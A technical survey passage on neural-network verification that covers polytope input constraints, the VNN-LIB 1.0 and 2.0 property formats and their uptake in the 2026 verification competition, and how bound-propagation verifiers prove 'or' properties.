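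The remaining error comes from the second ReLU. Its upper line covers x₁ − x₂ between −2 and 2, although the precondition rules out values above 0. If the tool also uses the precondition to compute intermediate bounds, it finds that this node is always inactive and replaces it with zero. The bound then becomes y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂), and α = 0 gives the exact minimum, 0.

| Where the tool uses x₁ ≤ x₂ | Range of x₁ − x₂ | Proven lower bound on y |
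|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −2 to 2 | −2 |
| Last minimisation only | −2 to 2 | −1 |
| Intermediate bounds as well | −2 to 0 | 0 |

Splitting the square into smaller boxes lets the tool discard those entirely on the wrong side of the diagonal, but the boxes that the diagonal crosses always contain some forbidden points. Below the origin, y is negative at those points, so no number of splits can prove y ≥ 0. Even the weaker claim y > −0.01 requires squares less than 0.01 wide, and repeated halving produces 128 of them along the lower half of the diagonal. Using the precondition in the last minimisation halves the error in each of these squares but never removes it.

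The example is extreme because the property holds with no margin. With some margin, the splitting eventually ends, but the number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in control systems, where slanted boundaries are common. The paper warns that approximating such boundaries with boxes causes a combinatorial explosion and that the search may never finish.

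### What a polytope costs

There is no general formula for the minimum of a linear function over a polytope, so each optimisation becomes a linear program. One linear program with a few inputs takes very little time, but a verifier may need hundreds of them for every box it examines, and it may examine millions of boxes. Standard solvers also run on CPUs and can't process a large batch in parallel the way a GPU evaluates the box formula.

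Zhou and colleagues compared Gurobi with their own GPU method inside a branch-and-bound verifier. Each round took 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, even when they stopped it after ten simplex steps. Their method produced bounds of similar accuracy in 0.0028 seconds, more than 880 times faster.

The input restriction is therefore a design choice. In their May 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues call α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, "a verifier that only supports box input domains". When a control property needs to hold only in a region of another shape, they advise users to rewrite it as an implication over a surrounding box. The tutorial also mentions polytopes as typical input sets for auto_LiRPA, the library that computes the tool's linear bounds. This fits the derivation above, in which a linear bound valid on a box is also valid on any polytope inside it. Luna's data structures impose the same restriction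 because they store one lower and one upper limit for each input, and a matrix for the outputs.

Habit is probably another reason researchers use boxes. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends α,β-CROWN to many kinds of nonlinear function but focuses on small boxes around a data point, citing simplicity and earlier practice.

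### Tools that take polytopes directly

Verifiers based on linear programming, such as Reluplex, Planet and Marabou, accept polytopes without special treatment, as Planet's stain model showed. Branch-and-bound tools that finish by solving a linear program for each linear piece of the network can add the user's inequalities to that program.

Two other tools, NNV and nnenum, use star sets. A star set consists of a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear inequalities that restrict the weights. Applying a network layer's matrix changes the centre and the vectors but not the inequalities, so the tools can compute a polytope's image under the matrix exactly. The ReLU nodes require more computation, because finding a node's exact range means solving a linear program.

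This works well when there are few inputs. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, nnenum verified 139 instances of the ACAS Xu benchmark, as many as their own tool. On oval22, a benchmark of image classifiers, nnenum verified 3 instances and their tool verified at least 22. The comparison is rough because nnenum's figures come from the 2021 competition, which used different hardware.

Zonotopes are more general than boxes but less general than polytopes. A zonotope is the image of a box under a linear map, so its sides can be tilted. The box usually has more dimensions than the zonotope. Minimising a linear function over a zonotope is as easy as minimising one over the original box. A tool that accepts only boxes can handle a zonotope if the user adds the linear map to the network as an extra first layer and gives the tool the original box as input.

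However, zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so the triangle in the example is not a zonotope. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) explain that adding linear inequalities on the original box produces a constrained zonotope, which can represent any convex polytope. They use such inequalities to speed up the search. The network's input and output sets are both images of the same box, so a condition for an unsafe output becomes an inequality on that box. The verifier can then discard inputs it has already proved safe. The procedure uses only matrix operations and runs on a graphics processor, but it starts from an ordinary zonotope.

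### Linear constraints on a graphics processor

The method in *Clip-and-Verify* brings linear constraints into α,β-CROWN without a linear programming solver. Suppose the tool wants the minimum of a·x + c over a box, and only points with g·x + h ≤ 0 count. It picks a number λ ≥ 0 and minimises

> a·x + c + λ(g·x + h)

over the whole box with the usual formula. At every permitted point the added term is zero or negative, so the result is a valid lower bound whatever λ is. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best λ gives the exact minimum when there is one constraint. As λ grows, the bound changes slope only where one of the combined coefficients passes through zero, so the tool can sort those points and find the best λ directly.

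For the second ReLU in the example, verification requires the maximum of x₁ − x₂ when x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. For a maximum, the tool subtracts the extra term, which leaves (1 − λ)(x₁ − x₂). The maximum of this expression over the square is 2|1 − λ|, which is 0 when λ = 1. The node is therefore inactive, and the proof succeeds without splitting.

Zhou and colleagues call this complete clipping. With several constraints, their procedure adjusts one λ at a time in a single pass, so the bound is valid but may not be the tightest possible. They also offer relaxed clipping, which shrinks the box to the smallest one containing every permitted point and reuses the box formula for all nodes. On a network with about 6,000 hidden nodes, recomputing the ranges this way took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while a full new round of bound propagation could take 10 seconds. Relaxed clipping doesn't tighten the bound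 in the example, though, because the triangle touches all four sides of the square.

The constraints in their experiments came mainly from the search itself. When the verifier assumes that a node is inactive, for example, that assumption becomes a linear constraint on the inputs. A user's precondition could enter in the same way, as Zhou and colleagues say that the method accepts constraints from other sources. They tested it on three competition benchmarks, which cover controller stability (lsnc), aircraft advisories (acasxu) and networks used in computer systems (nn4sys):

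| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but it was the faster method only on lsnc. On nn4sys it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping because the extra work on each subproblem took more time than it saved. The advantage of complete clipping was clearest on harder control problems. For a model of a quadrotor, the verifier without clipping timed out after three days, while complete clipping finished in about 22 hours. On a version with a larger region, relaxed clipping also timed out, and complete clipping took about 29 hours.

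Yarbrough and colleagues return to exact linear programs, but only for the last minimisation. Their method, Fit-LRP, also accepts a union of polytopes, for which it solves one linear program per polytope and keeps the worst result. In one test, which concerns a spacecraft's speed limit as it approaches a dock, the verifier has to show that a function is negative throughout a region with octagonal boundaries. For the slanted boundaries, the maximum of the linear bound was +23.1 over the enclosing box, which is inconclusive, but −0.82 over the actual region, which proves the property without a split.

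On a robot arm with its state space divided into 3,068 regions, adding Fit-LRP to Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of branches in the hardest region from 36,372 to 1,890 and the time for that region from over 1.7 minutes to 10.4 seconds. The total time for all regions fell by only 9%, from 9,701 to 8,806 seconds on one processor, so the benefit was concentrated in a few difficult cases.

Yarbrough and colleagues also report that, on the robot arm, a simple version of Fit-LRP on a single processor core was 3.3 times faster than α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor. Most of that speedup came from dividing the problem into regions, since ordinary Clip-and-Verify on one core was already 2.8 times faster when it worked region by region.

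The simple version does not use the constraints for intermediate bounds, so in the two-input example it would stop at −1. The combined version would reach 0, because clipping tightens the hidden nodes before the linear program finds the final minimum. Fit-LRP does not yet support graphics processors, and Yarbrough and colleagues consider such support essential for larger systems.

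## What the VNN-LIB format can say

A user who wants to try one property on several verifiers writes it in VNN-LIB, so a property that the format can't express is excluded before any algorithm runs. Version 1.0 allowed polytopes and other linear constraints, but the competition's tools worked mostly with a simpler form built around boxes. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, adds much of what the SMT-based tools offered, including constraints on hidden nodes and queries about several networks, though few of the queries in the 2026 competition needed these additions.

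### Version 1.0 on paper

The competition has used VNN-LIB since 2021. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the format, which combines two existing languages. An ONNX file holds the network, and a second file states the property in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. The property file only constrains variables that stand for the network's inputs (`X_0`, `X_1` and so on) and outputs (`Y_0`, `Y_1` and so on).

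Take a classifier with two inputs between 0 and 1 and three scores, where class 0 should always have the highest score. Apart from the lines that declare the variables, the counterexample query is:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

SMT-LIB puts the operator first, so `(>= Y_1 Y_0)` means that class 1 scores at least as high as class 0. All the assertions must hold together. Each limit on each input needs its own inequality, so real files are long. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness query for a network with 792 inputs takes a couple of thousand lines, although the mathematical statement fits on one.

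The 2023 paper explains the format through rules and examples, without a formal grammar or semantics. Two details show how much this left open.

A VNN-LIB property can be written to describe either safe outputs or a counterexample. In an example from Demarchi and colleagues, a cruise control network must suggest an acceleration between −3 and 1, and the property states this safe range. The competition, however, treats every file as the description of a counterexample. A tool that followed the competition's rule would search for an acceleration inside the safe range, find one at once and report that the property fails.

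The numbering of inputs is also ambiguous. The paper allows users to number the entries of a grid, such as an image, in a single sequence. It calls the order row-major, which means row by row. But its formula multiplies each index by the sizes of the earlier dimensions, which gives column-major order. In a grid with two rows and three columns, the second entry of the first row is `X_1` in row-major order and `X_2` according to the formula. Two programmers who follow the paper could therefore apply the same limits to different pixels.

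### The form that tools worked with

VNN-COMP restricts the format further. Ladner and colleagues state that for 2026 both the precondition and the postcondition must be an "or" of "and"s. Stan Bak, one of the organisers, wrote an example parser for the competition's files. David Shriver's Python package *vnnlib* accepts a wider range of files than Bak's parser, but its `read_vnnlib_simple` function can return results in the same form. The VNN-COMP website listed the package among the useful tools for entrants.

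The simplified form is a list of cases. Each case pairs a box of inputs with an "or" of "and"s over the outputs. The query above becomes a single case:

| Part of the query | Stored form |
|---|---|
| Input box | `X_0` from 0 to 1, `X_1` from 0 to 1 |
| First alternative | `Y_0` − `Y_1` ≤ 0, as the row (1, −1, 0) |
| Second alternative | `Y_0` − `Y_2` ≤ 0, as the row (1, 0, −1) |

This is almost exactly the input bound propagation needs. The box goes into the formula for the minimum, and the rows go into the specification matrix. An "or" in the precondition, as in the sixth ACAS Xu property, only adds cases to check.

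This form cannot express a condition that relates two inputs, or one that relates an input to an output. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stan Bak faced the second restriction in LinearizeNN, a competition benchmark about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They wanted to check that the network's output stays within a band around a linear function of its inputs. Citing the limits of VNN-LIB, they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output side of the network, followed by an extra linear layer, so that the inequality involved only outputs.

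Not all VNN-LIB files kept to the simple form. *TorchVNNLIB*, a tool developer's blog post, describes some that contain only input limits and a few output constraints, and others with nested "or"s and "and"s or non-standard operators. The developer found that a straightforward parser was slow and a fast one was fragile, so he or she converted the files to a binary format that loads 10 to 100 times faster.

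### Limits of the format and limits of the parsers

Published accounts disagree about whether version 1.0 allowed general linear arithmetic, such as a weighted sum of two outputs. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints. Roy and colleagues, who defined version 2.0, say it has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Cordeiro and colleagues describe version 1.0 as a subset of SMT-LIB's language for linear real arithmetic without quantifiers.

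The 2023 paper supports Roy and colleagues, since it adopts SMT-LIB for properties and does not restrict the arithmetic. CoCoNet, the graphical editor that Demarchi and colleagues released with the format, has a form for entering bounds on variables but also lets users write general SMT-LIB constraints. Ladner and colleagues cite Cordeiro and colleagues for their list of gaps, but Cordeiro and colleagues do not include linear arithmetic among the limits of expressiveness they name.

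The claim by Ladner and colleagues makes more sense as a description of practice. Version 1.0 allowed the precondition x₁ ≤ x₂, but a tool built on the simplified form had nowhere to store it. Because the format had no grammar, nobody could say a parser was wrong to reject a sum.

Version 1.0 of the format itself restricted a specification to one network and one input tensor (an array of numbers with any number of dimensions). Specifications could not refer to hidden nodes either. Demarchi and colleagues begin with a definition of properties that includes the outputs of every layer, but then narrow it to the network's input and final output.

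Benchmark designers sometimes changed the system under test to make verification practical. The nn4sys benchmark includes learned indexes, which are networks that predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree, in which a first network's prediction selects one of several second-stage networks. Because this selection step was inconvenient or impossible to verify, the benchmark uses one larger network trained to replace the tree. A proof about that network does not directly apply to the original design.

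### What version 2.0 adds

Version 2.0 began as a project of two master's students, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, with help from the Italian team behind version 1.0. Daggitt, who led the project, circulated a draft in July 2025, *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, hoping that the 2026 competition would adopt it. Daggitt announced the finished standard in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and Roy and colleagues published the formal foundations in May 2026.

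A query now begins with its version number and a declaration of each network, and the assertions follow. The next example compares two networks. Suppose that engineers have retrained a network f with two inputs, and that the result, g, should never differ from f by more than 0.1 when the first input is no larger than the second. After the version line, the counterexample query is:

```
(declare-network f
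  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] X[1]))
(assert (== X[0] A[0]))
(assert (== X[1] A[1]))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] B[0]) 0.1)
            (> (- B[0] Y[0]) 0.1)))
```

In the declarations, the numbers in square brackets are the tensors' shapes, while in the assertions they are the indices of single entries, counting from zero. The third assertion cuts the box down to a triangle. The next two give both networks the same input, and the last requires their outputs to differ by more than 0.1. If the query is unsatisfiable, the two networks agree within 0.1 on the whole triangle.

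The line `(isomorphic-to f)` states that g has the same structure as f but may have different weights. `equal-to` states that both declarations use the same model file, so a user can compare two runs of one network. Both lines let a verifier reuse results about one network, such as bounds on its nodes, when it analyses the other, without changing what the assertions mean. In version 1.0, users had to merge the networks into one file, which is not the file anyone deploys. Roy and colleagues object that merging hides the shared structure from the verifier.

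A network can have several inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a colour image and ten numbers of metadata and returns a bounding box and 1,000 class scores. The query gives each input and output tensor a name and a shape, and the verifier matches these tensors to those in the ONNX file by order. The user chooses the names, so re-exporting the network with different internal names does not break the query. Version 1.0, as Demarchi and colleagues described it, required the names in the query to match those in the ONNX file.

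Hidden nodes are an exception, because `declare-hidden` must give the tensor's name in the ONNX file. The user can then constrain a hidden value like any other variable, for instance by requiring a node's output to be at least 0.5. Marabou already accepted such constraints through Python, and VNN-LIB 2.0 makes them part of the common format.

An assertion can use addition, subtraction and multiplication, and it can combine inputs, hidden values and outputs. Variables can be multiplied together, so quadratic and other polynomial conditions are possible. The grammar has "and" and "or" but no "not". This doesn't limit what users can express, because each of the six comparisons has an opposite. For example, they can write < instead of negating ≥.

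| Constraint | 1.0 as published | Simplified form | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on each input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inequality between two inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inequality between an input and an output | Yes | No | Yes |
| Product of two variables | Sources differ | No | Yes |
| Hidden nodes | No | No | Yes |
| Several networks or input tensors | No | No | Yes |

The learned index would fit into version 2.0 without retraining. The query could have one alternative for each second-stage network, in which the first network's prediction falls in the range that selects that second-stage network and the selected network's answer is wrong.

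### Supporting only part of the standard

A verifier does not have to support the whole language. Daggitt's announcement mentions named "logics", modelled on those of SMT-LIB, which mark out subsets of the language. It also introduces standard commands through which a tool can report its capabilities. A developer can declare, for instance, that a tool accepts only queries about a single network. Roy and colleagues designed the format this way so that developers could switch to it without first adding support for multiple networks, hidden nodes or nonlinear arithmetic.

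A developer can add VNN-LIB 2.0 support to an existing verifier without changing the verifier itself. PyPI's *VNN-LIB Python* page describes a package that reads version 2.0 files, simplifies linear expressions, rewrites the formula as an "or" of "and"s and converts the result to the form used in earlier competitions. A verifier that relies on this package accepts the new format but can still prove only what it could before. Support for VNN-LIB 2.0 is therefore a weak guide to the properties that a tool accepts, unless one also knows which logic it declares.

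The shared parsers should at least reduce the number of private dialects. Daggitt reports that they run 2 to 1,000 times faster than the parsers in some existing verifiers.

### Numbers, types and ONNX

Each tensor in a version 2.0 query has a numeric type. With a type such as `float32`, the query is about the network as a computer runs it, including rounding. The type `real`, used in the example above, lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, as many verifiers already did implicitly. A proof about real numbers can fail for the deployed network, because rounding may push an output over a limit. Roy and colleagues chose to allow such proofs only where the query's author explicitly accepts them.

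The VNN-LIB standard requires both sides of a comparison to have the same type, and it does not convert between types. This limits one use that Roy and colleagues suggest for `isomorphic-to`, comparing a network with a quantised copy that stores its numbers less precisely. The two networks' declarations may use different types, but if their outputs have different types, no assertion can compare them directly. The user can instead declare everything as `real`, but this ignores the rounding that quantisation introduces.

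ONNX makes it hard to say exactly what a query means. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation has no mathematical definition of convolution, a basic operation in image networks. It describes the operator only as one that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Roy and colleagues deal with this by defining VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any model format must supply, including its numeric types, the function that each model computes and the meaning of comparisons and arithmetic. Once a format supplies these, every query has a defined meaning. They formalised the construction in Agda, a proof assistant that checks definitions and proofs by computer.

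VNN-LIB does not need a new version whenever ONNX changes. But its semantics is only as precise as the network theory behind it, and nobody has yet written a complete formal theory for ONNX. A working group has been developing definitions for part of ONNX since 2024 and had not announced a release date by 2026. The standard also calls for verifiers to reject a query whose networks use different versions of ONNX's operators, so an engineer who compares an old network with a newly exported one may have to convert one of them first.

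Without a formal definition of the network, the competition's organisers check each reported counterexample by running the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard tool for executing ONNX files. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this was flawed because one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample to the slightly relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct.

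In 2026 the input had to satisfy the query exactly. If the computed outputs satisfied it only to within 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use the result against tools that had claimed a proof. This spared those tools the penalty for a wrong answer, which is 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn.

### Questions that no query can ask

A query in version 2.0, as in version 1.0, can only express the condition that some inputs make all the assertions true. The assertions themselves contain no quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"). This is enough for ordinary safety properties, but not for a property that mixes the two, such as "every steering angle in this range is the output for some input". A counterexample would be an angle that no input produces, and expressing that requires a "for all" inside the query.

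The only unknowns in a query are the inputs of the networks it declares, and the number of networks is fixed. A user can describe ten steps of a controller by declaring ten copies of it, provided that sums and products can express how the system changes between steps. A user cannot express a claim about all future times. In 2023, Demarchi and colleagues noted that the language lacked temporal structure and suggested extending it for recurrent networks.

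The format also lacks sines, exponentials and division. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf has trigonometric formulas built into its network because version 1.0 could not express them, and they would still have to be built in under version 2.0.

VNN-LIB files can also still be long, because an assertion has to name each entry of a tensor separately. Setting a lower and upper limit on every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image takes 301,056 inequalities.

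A query also cannot refer to a network's derivatives, which describe how quickly an output changes as an input changes. A user might want to prove, for example, that a controller never responds too abruptly to a small change in speed. Roy and colleagues have received proposals to add derivatives and a standard format for proof certificates, but version 2.0 includes neither.

### Uptake in the 2026 competition

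Benchmark authors adopted version 2.0 quickly. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track existed only in version 2.0. Of these four, two compare several runs or several networks, one concerns a cruise control system with nonlinear conditions, and one has a network with several inputs.

| Benchmarks | Formats | Instances |
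|---|---|---|
| 24 in the regular track | 1.0 and 2.0 | 3,373 |
| 2 in the extended track | 1.0 and 2.0 | 45 |
| 4 in the extended track | 2.0 only | 200 |

At most 200 of the 3,618 instances (5.5%) therefore required the new features. Every instance in the regular track also had a version 1.0 file, so the main ranking did not depend on the new features. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could read most of the version 2.0 files and fell back to version 1.0 when they met an unknown construct. One entrant, SobolBox, accepted only version 1.0.

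A benchmark enters the competition's regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. This rule helps keep the main ranking conservative, because teams have little reason to vote for queries their own tools cannot read. None of the four benchmarks without a version 1.0 file got enough votes.

Six of the thirteen tools solved at least one instance from these four benchmarks: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and CORA. The fastest bound propagation tool was among those that adopted the richer format. Vibecheck, a newcomer, solved instances in all four benchmarks. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, so support for the new constructs need not take years.

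The multi-input benchmark, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, was the most selective, as only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved any of its instances. It has one network and 50 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Both tools found counterexamples for all 50, which shows that they can read such queries and search for violations. Because every instance had a counterexample, the benchmark did not test whether they can prove a property of a network with several inputs.

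PyRAT's developers had extended it to handle multiple inputs and entered it in every benchmark, but it solved none of the 50. The format was probably no longer the obstacle, at least for PyRAT.

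## How verifiers handle "or"

Both versions of VNN-LIB allow "or", but its position affects whether a tool based on bounds can prove the property. An "or" in the precondition, or in the counterexample query for a requirement like "always strong right", only increases the number of separate proofs needed. An "or" in the postcondition can make the proof fail even when every bound is exact.

### Lists of separate proofs

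A property that requires A and B at every input is the same as requiring A at every input and B at every input, so a tool can prove one and then the other, as with the four rivals in "always strong right".

A union of boxes in the precondition works the same way. The sixth ACAS Xu property has two boxes and four rival outputs, so the tool must check eight lower bounds, in any order.

α,β-CROWN keeps its unfinished boxes on a stack. For an "and", Li and colleagues explain, each condition gets its own entries on the stack, and the property holds once they have all gone. The tool can therefore cut the box finely for a difficult condition and finish an easy one in a single step.

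"A or B at every input" cannot be split this way, because it can be true even when A fails at some inputs and B fails at others.

### The smallest example

Take a network that returns its input unchanged, with x between −1 and 1, and the property

> x ≥ −0.1 or x ≤ 0.1

Every number satisfies at least one part. To prove this with bounds, a tool rewrites the parts as expressions that should not be negative, F₁ = x + 0.1 and F₂ = 0.1 − x. Both have a minimum of −0.9 on the box, F₁ at x = −1 and F₂ at x = 1. These bounds are exact, but neither part holds on the whole box, so checking them separately does not prove the property. The network has no ReLU nodes, so the tool cannot split on node states either.

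This property is trivial for an SMT solver. A counterexample would need an x that is both below −0.1 and above 0.1, and the simplex method detects the contradiction in its first check.

A bound propagation tool can prove the property by cutting the box at 0. On the right half, F₁ is at least 0.1, and on the left half, F₂ is at least 0.1. Only one part of the "or" has to hold on each half, and it can be a different part each time.

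The tool can also avoid the cut by averaging the two expressions:

> ½(x + 0.1) + ½(0.1 − x) = 0.1

If the average of two numbers is positive, at least one of them is positive, so this single bound proves the "or" on the whole box. The tool has to combine the expressions before it minimises, because averaging the two separate minima gives −0.9 again.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights work here because they make x cancel. In general, a tool can choose any non-negative weights λ₁ to λₖ that sum to 1 and compute the minimum of

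> λ₁F₁ + … + λₖFₖ

If this minimum is positive, then each point has at least one positive part. The converse also holds for linear expressions on a bounded convex set, such as a box or a convex relaxation of a network. If each point has at least one positive part, then some choice of weights makes the minimum positive.

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, reach this result with a linear program that computes the smallest number t such that, at some point in the set, every part is at most t. This t is the lowest value the largest part can take, so the "or" holds everywhere if t is positive. By linear programming duality, t equals the highest minimum that any choice of weights can give. In the identity example, both parts equal 0.1 at x = 0 and one is larger everywhere else, so t is 0.1, the same value that equal weights gave.

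The rule is a form of Farkas' lemma, which says that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of them is a contradiction. In the example, the query is x < −0.1 and −x < −0.1, and adding the two inequalities gives the contradiction 0 < −0.2.

The tool can compute the weighted minimum over a box without a linear programming solver. It adds up the weighted coefficients and then applies the usual box formula. The improvement comes from coefficients with opposite signs cancelling before the formula takes their absolute values.

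Banerjee and Singh use gradient ascent to adjust both the weights and the slopes of the ReLU lower lines. Any permitted weights give a valid bound, so the procedure can stop early. Giving one part all the weight reproduces that part's separate bound, so the best joint bound is never worse than the best separate one.

### Splitting on nodes or on inputs

The outputs that a real network can produce rarely form a convex set, so weights alone are not always enough. Consider this property, again with x between −1 and 1:

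> ReLU(x) ≤ 0.1 or ReLU(−x) ≤ 0.1

The "or" statement is true because one of the two nodes is always zero. But the minimum of the weighted combination is 0.1 minus the larger weight, which is at most −0.4. Splitting on the node states solves this, because one part of the "or" then holds throughout each case.

With a single node and a different property, splitting on the node state gets stuck:

> ReLU(x) ≥ 0.4 or ReLU(x) ≤ 0.6

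If the node is inactive, its output is 0 and the second part holds. If it is active, the output is x, which ranges from 0 to 1, and each part has a minimum of −0.4. This is the same problem as in the identity example, and the tool has no nodes left to split.

| Property | Node splits, separate bounds | Input splits, separate bounds | Weights, no splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ −0.1 or x ≤ 0.1 | Stuck | One split | Proved, bound 0.1 |
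| ReLU(x) ≥ 0.4 or ReLU(x) ≤ 0.6 | Stuck | Two splits | Proved, bound 0.1 |
| ReLU(x) ≤ 0.1 or ReLU(−x) ≤ 0.1 | Proved | One split | Fails, −0.4 at best |

Once a tool has fixed every node, bounding each part of the "or" separately is enough only if a single part holds throughout each remaining linear piece. Otherwise the tool has to consider the parts together, either with weights or with a linear program that contains all the query's output inequalities. Both methods are exact on a linear piece, so adding either one makes the search complete again. Planet and Marabou don't need this addition because their linear programs already contain all of these inequalities.

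Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) encode the "or" as an extra max layer in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, which gives the search one more choice to split on. They wanted a single procedure for properties with several "or"s, instead of the separate queries that Reluplex required.

The second property in the table also shows that a tool should apply the weights before it relaxes the ReLUs. If it combines the two rows in the specification matrix, ReLU(x) cancels and the bound is 0.1. If it first computes a linear bound in x for each part and then combines those bounds, the errors of the two relaxations remain. The best bound is then about −0.07, which does not prove the property.

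Input splitting needs no joint reasoning as long as the property holds with some margin. At least one part is then clearly positive at the centre of each box. In a small enough box, this part changes little and its bound is nearly exact, so the verifier can prove that it is positive throughout. Without a margin, the splitting may never end, as with the precondition x₁ ≤ x₂ earlier. For the property "x ≥ ⅓ or x ≤ ⅓", repeated halving never cuts at exactly ⅓. Weighting the two parts equally gives a bound of exactly 0, which proves the property because the inequalities are not strict.

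More inputs again mean more boxes. Suppose the identity network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the property is

> x₁ ≥ x₂ − 0.1 or x₁ ≤ x₂ + 0.1

Equal weights again prove the property, with a bound of 0.1. A tool that repeatedly halves the longer side and checks the two parts of the "or" separately produces 32 pieces along the diagonal, where the two parts overlap. This kind of search is infeasible even for a small colour image, which has 3,072 inputs.

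### What the tools check

For an "or", α,β-CROWN stores the parts as entries of one vector and bounds them all in the same backward pass. Li and colleagues explain that a box is finished as soon as any entry has a positive lower bound. An extra part adds little computing time because graphics processors handle such vectors in parallel. The check does not combine the entries, so for the identity example the tool depends on cutting the box. This is reasonable for control problems, which often have only a few inputs.

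LeCates and Wu describe a similar scheme for Luna, which records which rows of the specification matrix belong to which part and reports success if any part holds. Luna does not split boxes itself, so it would return "unknown" on the identity example and leave the splitting to the verifier that called it. When Luna adjusts the ReLU slopes, it maximises the sum of the separate lower bounds. In the example, that sum is −1.8, while the minimum of F₁ + F₂ is 0.2.

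Proving one part is enough only when the "or" is in the property. In a VNN-LIB file for local robustness, the "or" is in the counterexample query, so the verifier has to rule out every alternative. A tool that confused the two would declare a classifier robust after ruling out a single rival class.

The clipping method that Zhou and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN does combine the bounds from different parts of an "or". A counterexample must violate every part, so it can lie only where every part's linear lower bound is zero or negative, and the tool can remove the rest of the box. In the identity example, F₁'s bound leaves only x ≤ −0.1 and F₂'s leaves only x ≥ 0.1. No input satisfies both, so the property holds.

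This step would be unsound for an "and", because a counterexample then has to violate only one condition. For example, the property "x ≥ −0.1 and x ≤ 0.1" is false on the same range, but intersecting the regions where its two conditions fail again gives an empty box, so the tool would report a proof. Zhou and colleagues write the conditions with an "and" sign when they introduce the step, probably because all the violations have to occur together in the query.

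Relaxed clipping is weaker than the weighted combination because it always leaves a box. In the two-input example, the first round shrinks the range of each input only from ±1 to ±0.9, and it takes eleven rounds to empty the box. Complete clipping would be as strong as the weighted combination if the tool applied it to the output rows, but Zhou and colleagues describe using it for unstable hidden nodes. To bound F₂ where F₁ ≤ 0, complete clipping would minimise F₂ + λF₁, and λ = 1 immediately gives a lower bound of 0.2.

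They also found that clipping after splitting a box helps. Each half keeps the linear bounds of the whole box, and clipping can then tighten each half separately. On the aircraft benchmark, this order reduced the number of subproblems from 3.1 million to 2.6 million, although the running time hardly changed.

### Measurements on disjunctive properties

In the aircraft benchmark, the second, third and fourth properties each require proving an "or" with four parts. They account for 135 of the 186 instances, because the first four properties are checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each.

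In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 138 instances without clipping and 139 with it. At most 51 of the 138 can come from the other properties, so the tool must have proved an "or" in at least 87 cases. Separate checks and input splitting are evidently good enough for networks with five inputs.

Image classifiers have too many inputs for this approach. Banerjee and Singh consider whether adding the same small change to two images can make a network misclassify both. To rule this out, a verifier has to show that, for every permitted change, the network classifies the first image or the second correctly. Even if no single change causes both to be misclassified, each may be misclassified under a different change, so the difficulty is the same as in the identity example.

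They tested a pair of images on each of four small networks, two trained on handwritten digits and two on colour photographs. Joint bounds succeeded on all four networks, while separate bounds failed on every one. On one of the digit networks, the separate bound was −0.2. Combining the finished linear bounds with the best weights raised it to −0.05, still too low for a proof. The proof succeeded only when the tool adjusted the slopes and the weights together.

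Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) add splitting on node states to this method in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*. They point out that if each image has a harmful change of its own, a verifier that treats the images separately can never prove such a property, even with further splitting. In their experiments, they apply the same change to 50 images and ask what share the network is guaranteed to classify correctly. Each method had 50 minutes, and the figures are averages over ten sets of images.

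| Network | Node splits, separate bounds (α,β-CROWN) | Joint weights, no splits | Node splits and joint weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, standard training | 62.2% | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Photographs, robust training (DiffAI) | 53.8% | 51.6% | 59.0% |
| Digits, standard training | 83.6% | 60.6% | 84.2% |
| Digits, robust training (SABR) | 50.4% | 45.8% | 62.6% |

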